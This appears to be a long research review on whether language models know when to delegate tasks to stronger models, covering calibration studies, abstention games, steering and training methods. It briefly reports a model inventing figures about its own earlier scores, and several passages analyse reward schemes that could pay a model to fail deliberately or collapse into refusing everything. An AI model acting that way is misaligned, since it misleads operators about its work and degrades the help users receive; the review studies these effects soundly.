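Even if a gap in overconfidence follows entirely from skill, it can lead to large losses. Suppose the two models that state 80% on every task can each delegate to a stronger model that solves 90% of tasks, and the price of a call equals the value of 0.15 correct answers. The stated 80% implies that delegating gains only 0.10 correct answers per task, so both models keep every task. Delegating would actually gain 0.20 for the model that solves 70% of tasks and 0.60 for the one that solves 30%. After subtracting the price of the call, keeping the tasks loses the equivalent of 0.05 correct answers per task with the first model and 0.45 with the second, nine times as much, even though their estimates were the same.

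This is as simple to fix as Model B was. Once the operator has graded some tasks and moved the threshold, the system delegates everything and avoids the whole loss. It no longer uses the weaker model, which is the right decision at that price.

A limited budget is harder to deal with. If the system can delegate only half of the tasks, it has to choose them at random, as with Model A, and the pair with the 30% model solves 60%. If that model could rank its tasks perfectly, the pair would solve 75%, and changing the threshold can't make up the 15-point difference.

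The correction also has to work when the tasks change. In the terminal experiment, it would have worked surprisingly well. Subtracting 22 points from Tmax-9B's estimates, a correction based on TBLite, would have left their average only 2 points too high on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same method would have left Qwen3.5-9B's average 3 points too high. Ghosh and Panday's results are less encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident by 9 points on HellaSwag and overconfident by 42 on TriviaQA, so a correction learned on HellaSwag would have made its TriviaQA estimates even worse.

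Stated confidence may also be too coarse for fine control over how many tasks a model delegates. Cacioli cites a finding that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 78% of their answers fall on just three round numbers. If a model gives a third of its tasks "90%", raising the threshold past 90 delegates that whole third at once. A system with the budget to delegate only some of those tasks has to choose among them some other way.

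## Do models act on what they know about themselves?

An operator who moves the threshold is deciding for the model. To decide for itself, a model needs a signal that it is likely to fail, and it has to use that signal when it chooses. Psychologists call having the signal *monitoring* and using it *control*, after a framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990. People can have either without the other. For example, a driver may notice that she is getting sleepy and keep driving, while another who notices nothing stops every two hours because his employer requires it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, found that researchers still disagree about how far language models can do either.

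### Why a stated confidence may show neither

A model that reports 70% confidence may not have drawn on any information about itself. Its training text includes many people saying how sure they are, so it can produce a plausible number from the question's surface features. The number may also reflect how firmly the model has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's confidence in an answer predicted whether the model would later keep that answer or replace it with "I don't know" better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

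Nor does a stated confidence show that the model will act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

so the cut-off is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Barkan and colleagues had found roughly rational choices based on inflated estimates, but the stakes in their experiment never changed.

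Wang and colleagues then applied the cut-off themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. They take gains like this as a sign that the models' confidence was useful but the models weren't acting on it. However, refusing every question would have scored 0, which is higher than the corrected scores of all ten models. The gains therefore show that the models should have abstained far more, but not that their stated confidence identified the right questions to abstain on.

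### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studies models' choices instead of asking how confident they are. The method borrows from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a test. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. Beforehand, the model sees 50 other questions with its own answers and is told which ones the teammate got right. Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

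Every model had also answered all the questions in an ordinary test. If a model can tell what it doesn't know, it should delegate the questions it got wrong there more often than the ones it got right. But it could also do this by noticing that a question looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for the subject, the type of answer required, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models that return the probabilities they assign to possible answers, Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

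The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely decisions followed earlier correctness after controlling for these surface features. Zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored significantly above zero, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest score was 0.3 and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. Correctness therefore explained at most about 9% (0.3²) of the variation in decisions that the surface features did not explain.

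That figure is low partly because the model must have a signal, the signal must separate right answers from wrong ones, and the model must use it. Ackerman tried to isolate the last step by using the entropy of the answer probabilities as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Entropy in the ordinary test predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The probabilities predicted correctness moderately well at best, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

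Reluctance to delegate can also lower the correlation between a model's decisions and its correctness. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions right and delegates only 20. Even if it would have got all 20 wrong, the correlation is just 0.33. A low score can come from a badly placed threshold for delegating as well as from poor judgement about which questions to delegate.

Some models did have badly placed thresholds. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on all four sets of questions, and in 15 of the 16 combinations they answered significantly too often instead of delegating. GPT-5 was the most extreme. Some models hardly ever delegated even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right, while Grok 3 tended to delegate too much. Since models of similar ability differed this much, Ackerman suspects that the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's manner, also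 affect its willingness to delegate.

Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy on the ordinary test. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it gave its earlier score as 22% in one reply and 64% in others, and it made up at least some of these figures.

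If a model judges well when to delegate, its team should score higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, beating its better member by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member, so always delegating or never delegating would have been better than letting the model choose.

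Still, models showed more self-knowledge in the game than when asked directly. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their replies followed the surface features more closely than their delegation decisions had, and in most cases followed entropy less closely. The effect was weaker but still present when models had to output only the decision and saw the question again if they chose to answer.

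### The Second Chance Game

A model can detect that it is likely to be right without being able to predict its answer. Ackerman's other game tests whether models can make that prediction. The model is given a question from the ordinary test and told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and give a different answer.

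Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said only that the response had been lost. The score is the increase over the neutral version as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it scores 40/80, or 0.5, which is about the highest score any model got. On a four-option question, a model could change its answer 75% of the time by picking at random, without knowing its first answer, but every model changed its answer much less often than that.

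Ackerman checked whether cruder strategies could explain the changes:

- Random guessing would have produced chance-level accuracy on questions the model had got wrong before, but accuracy was higher than that.
- Deliberately picking an implausible option would have steered models away from their original second choice, which most of them picked.
- Adding noise would have spread the probabilities more evenly than before. This did happen with several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

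Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. All three belong to the family that was most reluctant to delegate, and Ackerman concludes that the two games measure separate skills.

### How much of the signal reaches the decision

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that models act on their confidence. The team at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to the option it chose. GPT-4o then answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The recorded probability predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant sources. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft threshold at about 77% confidence, below which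 it tended to abstain.

But GPT-4o used only a little of this information when deciding whether to abstain. The recorded probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Abstaining on the same number of questions, but choosing those with the lowest recorded probabilities, would have raised its accuracy on the rest to about 94%, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and because GPT-4o's preferred answer sometimes changed once it could abstain.

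To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. The pattern was Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions minus its average on 25 low-confidence ones. Adding it cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This does not settle whether confidence itself caused the change, because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern therefore probably includes a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

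Wording also mattered a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The first prompt had therefore failed to bring out a response that Gemma was capable of.

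### Taking the decision out of the model's hands

If a model has signals it doesn't use, a program around it could use them. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. Before working on a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports how confident it is that it knows the answer. It then solves the problem and rates its solution. A simple classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 other problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or have the model try again, up to four attempts in total. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and stated doubts, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model picks one without seeing the ratings.

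The harness sends a problem back to the same model, but a system could use the same decision to call a stronger one. Cao and colleagues tested it on 1,859 problems in science, programming and reasoning about images:

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
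| Four attempts, combined by a model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The gain over a single attempt was 12 points on a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on programming and 5 on images. In one case, Sonnet had to name the Vietnamese province where a Ming general first suffered a major defeat. It estimated its chance of being right at 30% beforehand and 18% after its first answer. The harness used all four attempts, each of which named a different province, and the final judge picked the right one.

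We can't tell from these gains alone how much the confidence ratings contributed, because extra attempts help even when they are assigned at random. In a test by Cao and colleagues on 100 problems, accuracy was 44.0% with a single attempt, 47.0% with the full harness, and 45.7% with the same number of retries as the harness but assigned at random. The ratings therefore added 1.3 points, far too little to distinguish from luck with so few problems.

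The title is also a little too strong. In an ordinary call, a model can't start afresh or ask another copy to judge its attempts, so the harness gave Sonnet new options. Sonnet could already have reasoned for longer when it was unsure, but Cao and colleagues found no consistent tendency to do that across nine models.

Their tests of those nine models are encouraging for delegation. Only Sonnet passed every check, but most of the others failed on calibration, which a fitted cut-off can correct. MiniMax M2.7 solved 27% of the test problems, compared with Sonnet's 58%. Yet its ratings after solving had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet. With only 100 problems per model, that difference may not be real, but MiniMax's ratings were clearly informative. Gemma 4's confidence before solving had an AUROC of 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

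### A weak signal before training

A model might have information about its own uncertainty but not use it in decisions, because nothing in its training has connected the two. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The paper's hypothesis is that the model already has this information in weak form, and that later training connects it to the model's confidence reports and decisions to delegate.

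The study used two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare that with how uncertain it is between the options when it answers the question separately. The other is a version of the Delegate Game. The hypothesis makes four predictions, and the results supported each of them:

1. The link between stated confidence and uncertainty should exist before any special training. It was above chance in the pre-trained model, and it strengthened after training to follow instructions and again after fine-tuning on the task.
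2. Training on one task should help with the other. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game improved the confidence reports, although the training examples had contained only "answer" or "delegate" and no confidence figures.
3. Training should make uncertainty easier to read from the model's activations by a simple weighted sum while it reports its confidence, and it did.
4. Altering the relevant activations should alter the reports. It did, and it left the accuracy of the answers largely unchanged.

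The transfer between tasks is the hardest result to explain if fine-tuning merely taught the model a separate habit for each task. The intervention also matters because it changed what the model reported about its answers but barely changed the answers themselves. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* extended the idea to delegation in a larger model. Steering along directions linked to uncertainty changed how often the model delegated. Removing those directions had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the model probably has other ways of reaching the same decision.

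Improving one kind of self-assessment may not usually improve others. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that improvements in models' confidence reports carried over well to new subjects but less readily to other kinds of self-assessment. Training on several kinds at once only partly solved this.

The Llama-3.1-8B study also measures self-knowledge against the model's uncertainty, not against whether its answers are right. A model that is certain of a wrong answer and accurately reports that certainty would score perfectly, yet it would keep a task it should delegate.

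### A missing signal or an unused one

A model may delegate poorly because it has no useful signal of when it will fail, or because it has one and doesn't use it. If the signal is missing, neither the model's stated confidence nor its activations will predict its failures, and a different prompt or threshold will change how often it delegates but not how well it chooses what to delegate. If the signal is present but unused, an external rule based on it should choose better than the model does at the same rate of delegation. A little training should also improve the model's choices without improving its skill at the tasks.

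GPT-4o's abstentions and the Llama results are consistent with models having a signal about their own limits but not using it. GPT-4o would have chosen far better when to abstain if it had followed its own probabilities. Ackerman's token-probability results suggest that some models lack the signal, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Even at 0.75, the top of that range, a model that solves half its tasks and delegates the half it is least sure of would pass on only about 68% of its failures, under the bell-curve assumption. Most models seem to have both problems, in different proportions.

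The signal may also come too late. Token probabilities show how sure a model is once it is ready to answer, so they can't help it decide whether to delegate before it starts. Cao and colleagues describe a programming problem that needed only a few lines of code. Sonnet put its confidence at 30% before trying and 99% afterwards, so a system that relied on the earlier figure would have delegated it unnecessarily. But timing does not seem to be the main problem, because ratings made after an attempt are not reliably better than ratings made before it. Gemma 4's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested also did slightly worse after seeing the finished patch.

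An operator can find out which problem a model has by having it attempt a sample of tasks and decide whether to delegate each one, then grading the attempts. The operator then compares how many failures each of three methods catches: the model's own choices, a rule that delegates the same number of tasks by lowest stated confidence, and a random selection of that size. If the rule catches more failures than the model does, the operator should use the rule. If the rule does no better than random selection, the model's stated confidence doesn't help identify which tasks to delegate, and the operator needs a router, a different source of confidence or more training.

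## Can a weaker model be trained to know when to delegate?

Small models can learn to delegate much better than they do by default, at least on questions like the ones they trained on. In one study, a trained model with 4 billion parameters closed about 65% of the accuracy gap between itself and a much larger model while delegating 15% of the questions. But training a model to judge its own ability also changes the model, and one simple method destroyed most of the skill that the models were learning to assess.

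### Judging an answer and judging a question

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has produced is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, before answering, that it can answer a question correctly. This is the same as in-advance confidence. A cascade can use P(True), but a phone model that has to decide whether to delegate proofreading an email before attempting it needs something like P(IK).

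Larger models gave useful estimates of P(True) when the question came in the right format. For P(IK), the team trained models on questions whose outcomes the team already knew, and the predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of question. Later methods differ mainly in what they reward, and with each reward the model can learn something other than its own limits.

### Five attempts and a label

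Yang and colleagues first checked how models decide whether to delegate without any training. They gave 490 mathematics questions to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and asked each model to choose whether to solve or delegate each question. Every model kept more questions than it could solve, and some kept nearly all of them.

They then trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families:

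1. The untrained model attempts each training question five times, and a program marks the attempts.
2. The marks become a label. In mathematics, the label is "solve" if at least one attempt is right. The science questions are multiple choice, where a lucky guess is more likely, so "solve" requires at least three right answers with the options shuffled each time. Every other question gets "delegate".
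3. The model trains to produce the label from the question alone.
4. The trained model attempts the test questions five times, and the researchers compare its decisions with new labels based on those attempts.

The last step matters because a model that loses skill during training could match its old labels perfectly and still be wrong about what it can do now.

Three versions of the training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a target text. In the first version, the target was the label alone. In the second, it was a justification for the label, written by the model itself, followed by the label. The third was the same as the second, except that a much larger model wrote the justification.

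The fourth version used reinforcement learning and had no target text. The model wrote its own reasoning and a decision, and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. This required a warm-up because the untrained Qwen models chose to attempt almost every question themselves. When a model makes the same decision in all 16 tries at a question, every try earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. Yang and colleagues therefore started with questions on which the model's decisions varied. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these were only 183 of the 2,260 mathematics questions. Without the warm-up, the trained 8-billion-parameter model attempted 484 of the 490 test questions itself instead of delegating them.

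### What happens to the skill

The main measure of decision quality is macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for solving and one for delegating. Each F1 score combines how often that decision was right when made with the share of questions calling for it that received it. Perfect decisions score 1. For the 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, always solving scores 0.43 and deciding at random scores 0.47.

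This table gives averages over the six models. "Skill kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before it.

| Training | Mathematics: macro F1 | Mathematics: skill kept | Science: macro F1 | Science: skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Label only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Own justification | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Larger model's justification | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
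| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

The label-only averages combine very different results from individual models. In mathematics, the two largest Qwen models kept 84% and 89% of their skill, and their decisions were nearly as good as after reinforcement learning. The two smallest kept 10% to 13%, and the OLMo2 models kept 2% to 3%. In science, no model kept half of its skill.

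In science, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model's decisions matched the original labels better and better over three passes through the training data. But those labels reflected what the model could do before training, and its accuracy collapsed after the first pass, so its decisions matched its current ability less and less.

The loss matters only if the same copy also has to solve the questions. An operator could keep the original for solving and use the damaged copy only to decide when to delegate, but storing both models would take up significant space on a phone.

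The comparison also makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because the supervised versions changed the model in steps ten times as large and had no penalty for drifting from the original. Yang and colleagues tried gentler supervised training on the two smallest models. For the 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, the best version mixed ordinary problem-solving into the training. It scored 0.75 with no loss of skill, while reinforcement learning scored 0.85 in the same experiment. In science, the best gentler version scored 0.65, against 0.67 for reinforcement learning, but it still lost 11% of the model's skill. Reinforcement learning still leads, but its lead in decision quality is much smaller than the label-only results suggest.

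The average could also stay the same if the model got better at some questions and worse at others. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels changed in tests on mathematics and programming. Retesting an unchanged model would change about 5.4% of them, so there is no sign of hidden losses.

### How much comes from recognising the type of question

The mathematics test mixes 300 school word problems, 100 competition-style problems and 90 problems from AIME, a demanding American competition. A model could score well by recognising AIME problems and delegating them. To test for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each source. This randomly changed which questions were delegated but kept the number from each source the same.

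For the 4-billion-parameter model, shuffling lowered macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.70. Before training it had been 0.51. About two thirds of the improvement could therefore come from knowing which type of question to delegate, and the rest comes from choosing well within a type. Recognising types is useful as long as the mix of work stays the same. (A comparison with a different model's successes gives a better test of whether the model has learned about itself.)

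Checking whether several answers agree, the method described earlier, is a strong alternative that needs no training. In mathematics, checking five answers from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model gave a macro F1 of 0.78, close to the trained model's 0.80. In science, it gave 0.75, compared with the trained model's 0.64. But the trained model uses fewer tokens. In mathematics, it decides in about 150 tokens, without producing even one full answer.

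### Does the training carry over?

Training on science prepared models well for mathematics. The two smallest models scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics after training only on science, almost as high as after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics prepared models less well for science. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 on science after this training, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.51, about the same as random decisions.

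Yang and colleagues then gave both models 722 Python programming problems, a kind of task that neither had seen in the delegation training. Before that training, the models delegated at most two problems on average, although the smaller one solved only 56% and the larger one 68%. These are the results afterwards, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Model | Trained on | Problems delegated | Success on problems kept | Success on problems delegated | Share of failures delegated |
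|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 17% | 67% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 13% | 63% | 13% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 8% | 72% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 11% | 74% | 18% | 28% |

(The success rates on delegated problems come from having the small models attempt them anyway.)

The models usually delegated the right problems, but they delegated too few. They would have failed at least 80% of the problems they delegated, yet they kept most of the problems they failed. This looks more like a badly set threshold for delegating than an inability to tell which problems they would fail. The model assigns a probability to the word "delegate", so an operator with some graded programming problems could try using them to set a lower probability at which the system delegates.

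### What trained delegation is worth

Yang and colleagues tested routing on the 490 mathematics questions by pairing the two small models with Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. Random delegation used the same number of calls as the trained model.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60% | 69% |
| Small model decides, untrained | 64% | 70% |
| Random delegation | 65% | 72% |
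| Small model decides, trained | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 86% | 86% |
| Questions delegated after training | 96 (20%) | 73 (15%) |

The performance gap recovered by the trained 4-billion-parameter model is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{0.80 - 0.69}{0.86 - 0.69} \approx 0.65$$

and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model it is about 0.52. Random delegation would score 0.15 and 0.20. For the larger of the two small models, the 73 calls added about 52 correct answers, where 73 random calls would have added about 12.

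Random delegation is an easy baseline to beat in this test, though. A rule that delegated 73 of the 90 AIME problems would probably beat it too, without any self-knowledge.

The 4-billion-parameter model also kept at least half of the roughly 150 questions it failed on its own. Part of the reason may lie in the labels. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

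$$1 - (1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

so two thirds of such problems get the label "solve". In use, the model answers once and usually gets them wrong. The reward therefore teaches it to keep problems that it is likely to fail. Stricter labels, which required three or five correct attempts, gave decisions of broadly similar quality, so this can't be the whole explanation.

This reward can't encourage the model to fail deliberately. The labels come from the original model and stay fixed during training, so getting worse at mathematics doesn't increase its reward. Methods that grade the model's answers and its self-assessment together lack this protection.

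### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by paying 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to report its doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

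It isn't obvious that this is safe. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and collect a perfect Brier score. To see why that doesn't pay, let $p$ be the true chance that an answer is right. The average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$, and then equals $p^2$. An honest answer with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

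The logarithmic rule, another standard scoring rule, would fail here. It gives $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly as $q = 0.5$, scores −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with $q = 0$ scores better because it still gets 0. Damani and colleagues trace the problem to the rule's unlimited penalties.

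The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its success rate, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
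|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier judges answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with the usual reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA but left its stated confidence useless for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.50. Training with the confidence reward instead raised AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, the confidence-trained model's calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, but its AUROC barely changed. For delegation, worse calibration is less of a problem than worse ranking.

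Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so a model could earn much of this reward by noticing that a paragraph was missing, which is a narrower skill than self-knowledge. The result on the other tests suggests that the model learned more than to spot missing paragraphs.

The method also suits a cascade better than a phone that decides in advance, because the model states its confidence after reasoning and answering. Supervised training caused problems here too. In a version for mathematics, a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning gave the best calibration but sharply lowered accuracy in other subjects.

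### Rewarding agreement between answers and self-reports

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, test a model on each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and only whether the model knows it in the other. Their method, ESMA, gives one point for a right answer and one point if the model's yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. ESMA makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each on both prompts, and moves the model towards the copies that did best, instead of calculating the adjustment directly.

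When training rewarded the model only for accurate self-reports, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and to report each time that it didn't know. Its self-reports were almost always accurate, but its accuracy on the trivia was close to zero. Slower training avoided this collapse, but trivia accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%.

The extra point for a right answer removes the incentive to fail deliberately, because a predicted success earns two points and a predicted failure earns one. But the model still gains nothing by trying to answer questions it is likely to get wrong. If it has a chance $p$ of answering correctly, "yes" earns $2p$ on average, while "no" earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so "no" is the best report whenever $p$ is below one half. Skill on hard questions could therefore decline without lowering the reward. In practice, accuracy fell by one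 percentage point in the smallest Qwen model and rose in the others.

Training improved the self-reports a lot. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B reported knowing 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. These percentages are calculated from the published accuracy and error rates. Park and colleagues summarise the distance between two such rates with $d'$, which is 0 when self-reports carry no information. It rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

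The same model's accuracy on trivia rose from 36% to 51%. Newly learned facts are unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the training probably changed how the model answers. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached a $d'$ of 0.87 with almost no change in accuracy, so most of the gain in self-knowledge doesn't depend on the increase in accuracy or on ESMA's unusual training method.

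Simple agreement between a model's self-reports and its results can be very misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always claiming to know would have matched more often. Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains models to refuse questions outside their knowledge. Agreement rose from 60% to 78%, but accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, so always claiming not to know would have done just as well. The R-Tuned model's $d'$ was below zero, meaning it claimed knowledge slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

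Training for calibration alone was disappointing too. It cut Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64.

Two tests show how far ESMA's improvement extends beyond the questions used in training. In one, a small model first learned facts about invented events and was then trained with ESMA on real trivia. Its $d'$ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it was never asked during training whether it knew them. In the other, models trained only on trivia were tested on school science questions that require reasoning. Their $d'$ rose too, but only to between 0.22 and 0.53. People can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but they may discover how hard a problem is only halfway through solving it, and much of the work worth delegating involves problems of this kind.

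### Putting a price on help

An operator can penalize a model for getting help and observe when it still does so, instead of asking it about its ability. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2026) takes this approach. It trains a model to answer questions with a search tool available, rewarding right answers and penalizing searches. The model gets a higher reward if it doesn't search when it can answer from memory, so a search becomes a sign that it doesn't know the answer.

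The penalty for searching determines what the model learns. If the penalty is close to zero, the best policy is to search every time, and a search no longer reveals anything about what the model knows. The best policy is never to search if the penalty is larger than the reward for a right answer. Because the model learns to answer and to ask for help at the same time, training also gives it little incentive to keep knowledge that it can look up for a small penalty.

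Yang and colleagues tested a reward that included a penalty for delegating, with a stronger model as the source of help. The reward applied the earlier delegation rule during training, giving the small model $w$ for keeping a question and $s - c$ for delegating it. Their original reward depended only on the small model's ability. Both models' answers stayed fixed throughout, so the small model couldn't increase its reward by answering worse.

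The difference is large. Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of the science questions. Calling Qwen3-32B would fix 29.9 percentage points of that, and both models failed on the other 19.2. A small model that delegated exactly the questions it couldn't answer would therefore waste about two calls in five. With the priced reward, the model chose which questions to delegate better than every other practical method tested at similar delegation rates.

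But at higher prices, the trained models stopped delegating altogether. When a model keeps a question on every try, every try earns the same reward, so training gives it no signal that a call would have been worth the money. Operators who pay the most per call have the greatest need for careful delegation, but they are also the most likely to end up with a model that never delegates.

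## Does the model know itself, or only which questions are hard?

A small model could delegate well without any information about its own abilities. Some questions are hard for nearly every language model, and a small model that recognises them can delegate many of the questions it would fail. It would delegate the same questions even if its own strengths and weaknesses were different.

The models that Yang and colleagues trained to delegate may work this way. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems rated by difficulty, their trained 4-billion-parameter model attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Delegating more of the hard problems is sensible, but a model that had only learned to guess the ratings would do the same.

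### Holding another model's success fixed

Comparing the small model with a second model helps tell the two explanations apart. Suppose two programming problems are equally hard for the second model, but the small model can solve only one of them. If the small model keeps that one and delegates the other, the problems' difficulty for the second model can't explain the choice.

Partial correlation, which Ackerman used to control for surface features in the Delegate Game, makes this comparison across all the problems at once. First, predict the small model's decision on each problem from the second model's success rate, and note how far the actual decision departs from the prediction. Then do the same for the small model's own success rate. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of departures:

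$$r_{do\mid m} = \frac{r_{do} - r_{dm}\,r_{om}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dm}^2)(1-r_{om}^2)}}$$

Here $d$ is the decision to keep a problem, $o$ is the small model's success rate, $m$ is the second model's success rate, and each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation. A result of zero means that the decisions correlate with the small model's success rate only as much as the second model's success rate would predict.

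Yang and colleagues ran this test on the 722 Python problems described earlier. Their second model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which comes from a different laboratory and learned from different data. Every model attempted each problem 32 times. The researchers also built a rule that delegated the same number of problems as the trained model did, but chose the ones OLMoE solved least often.

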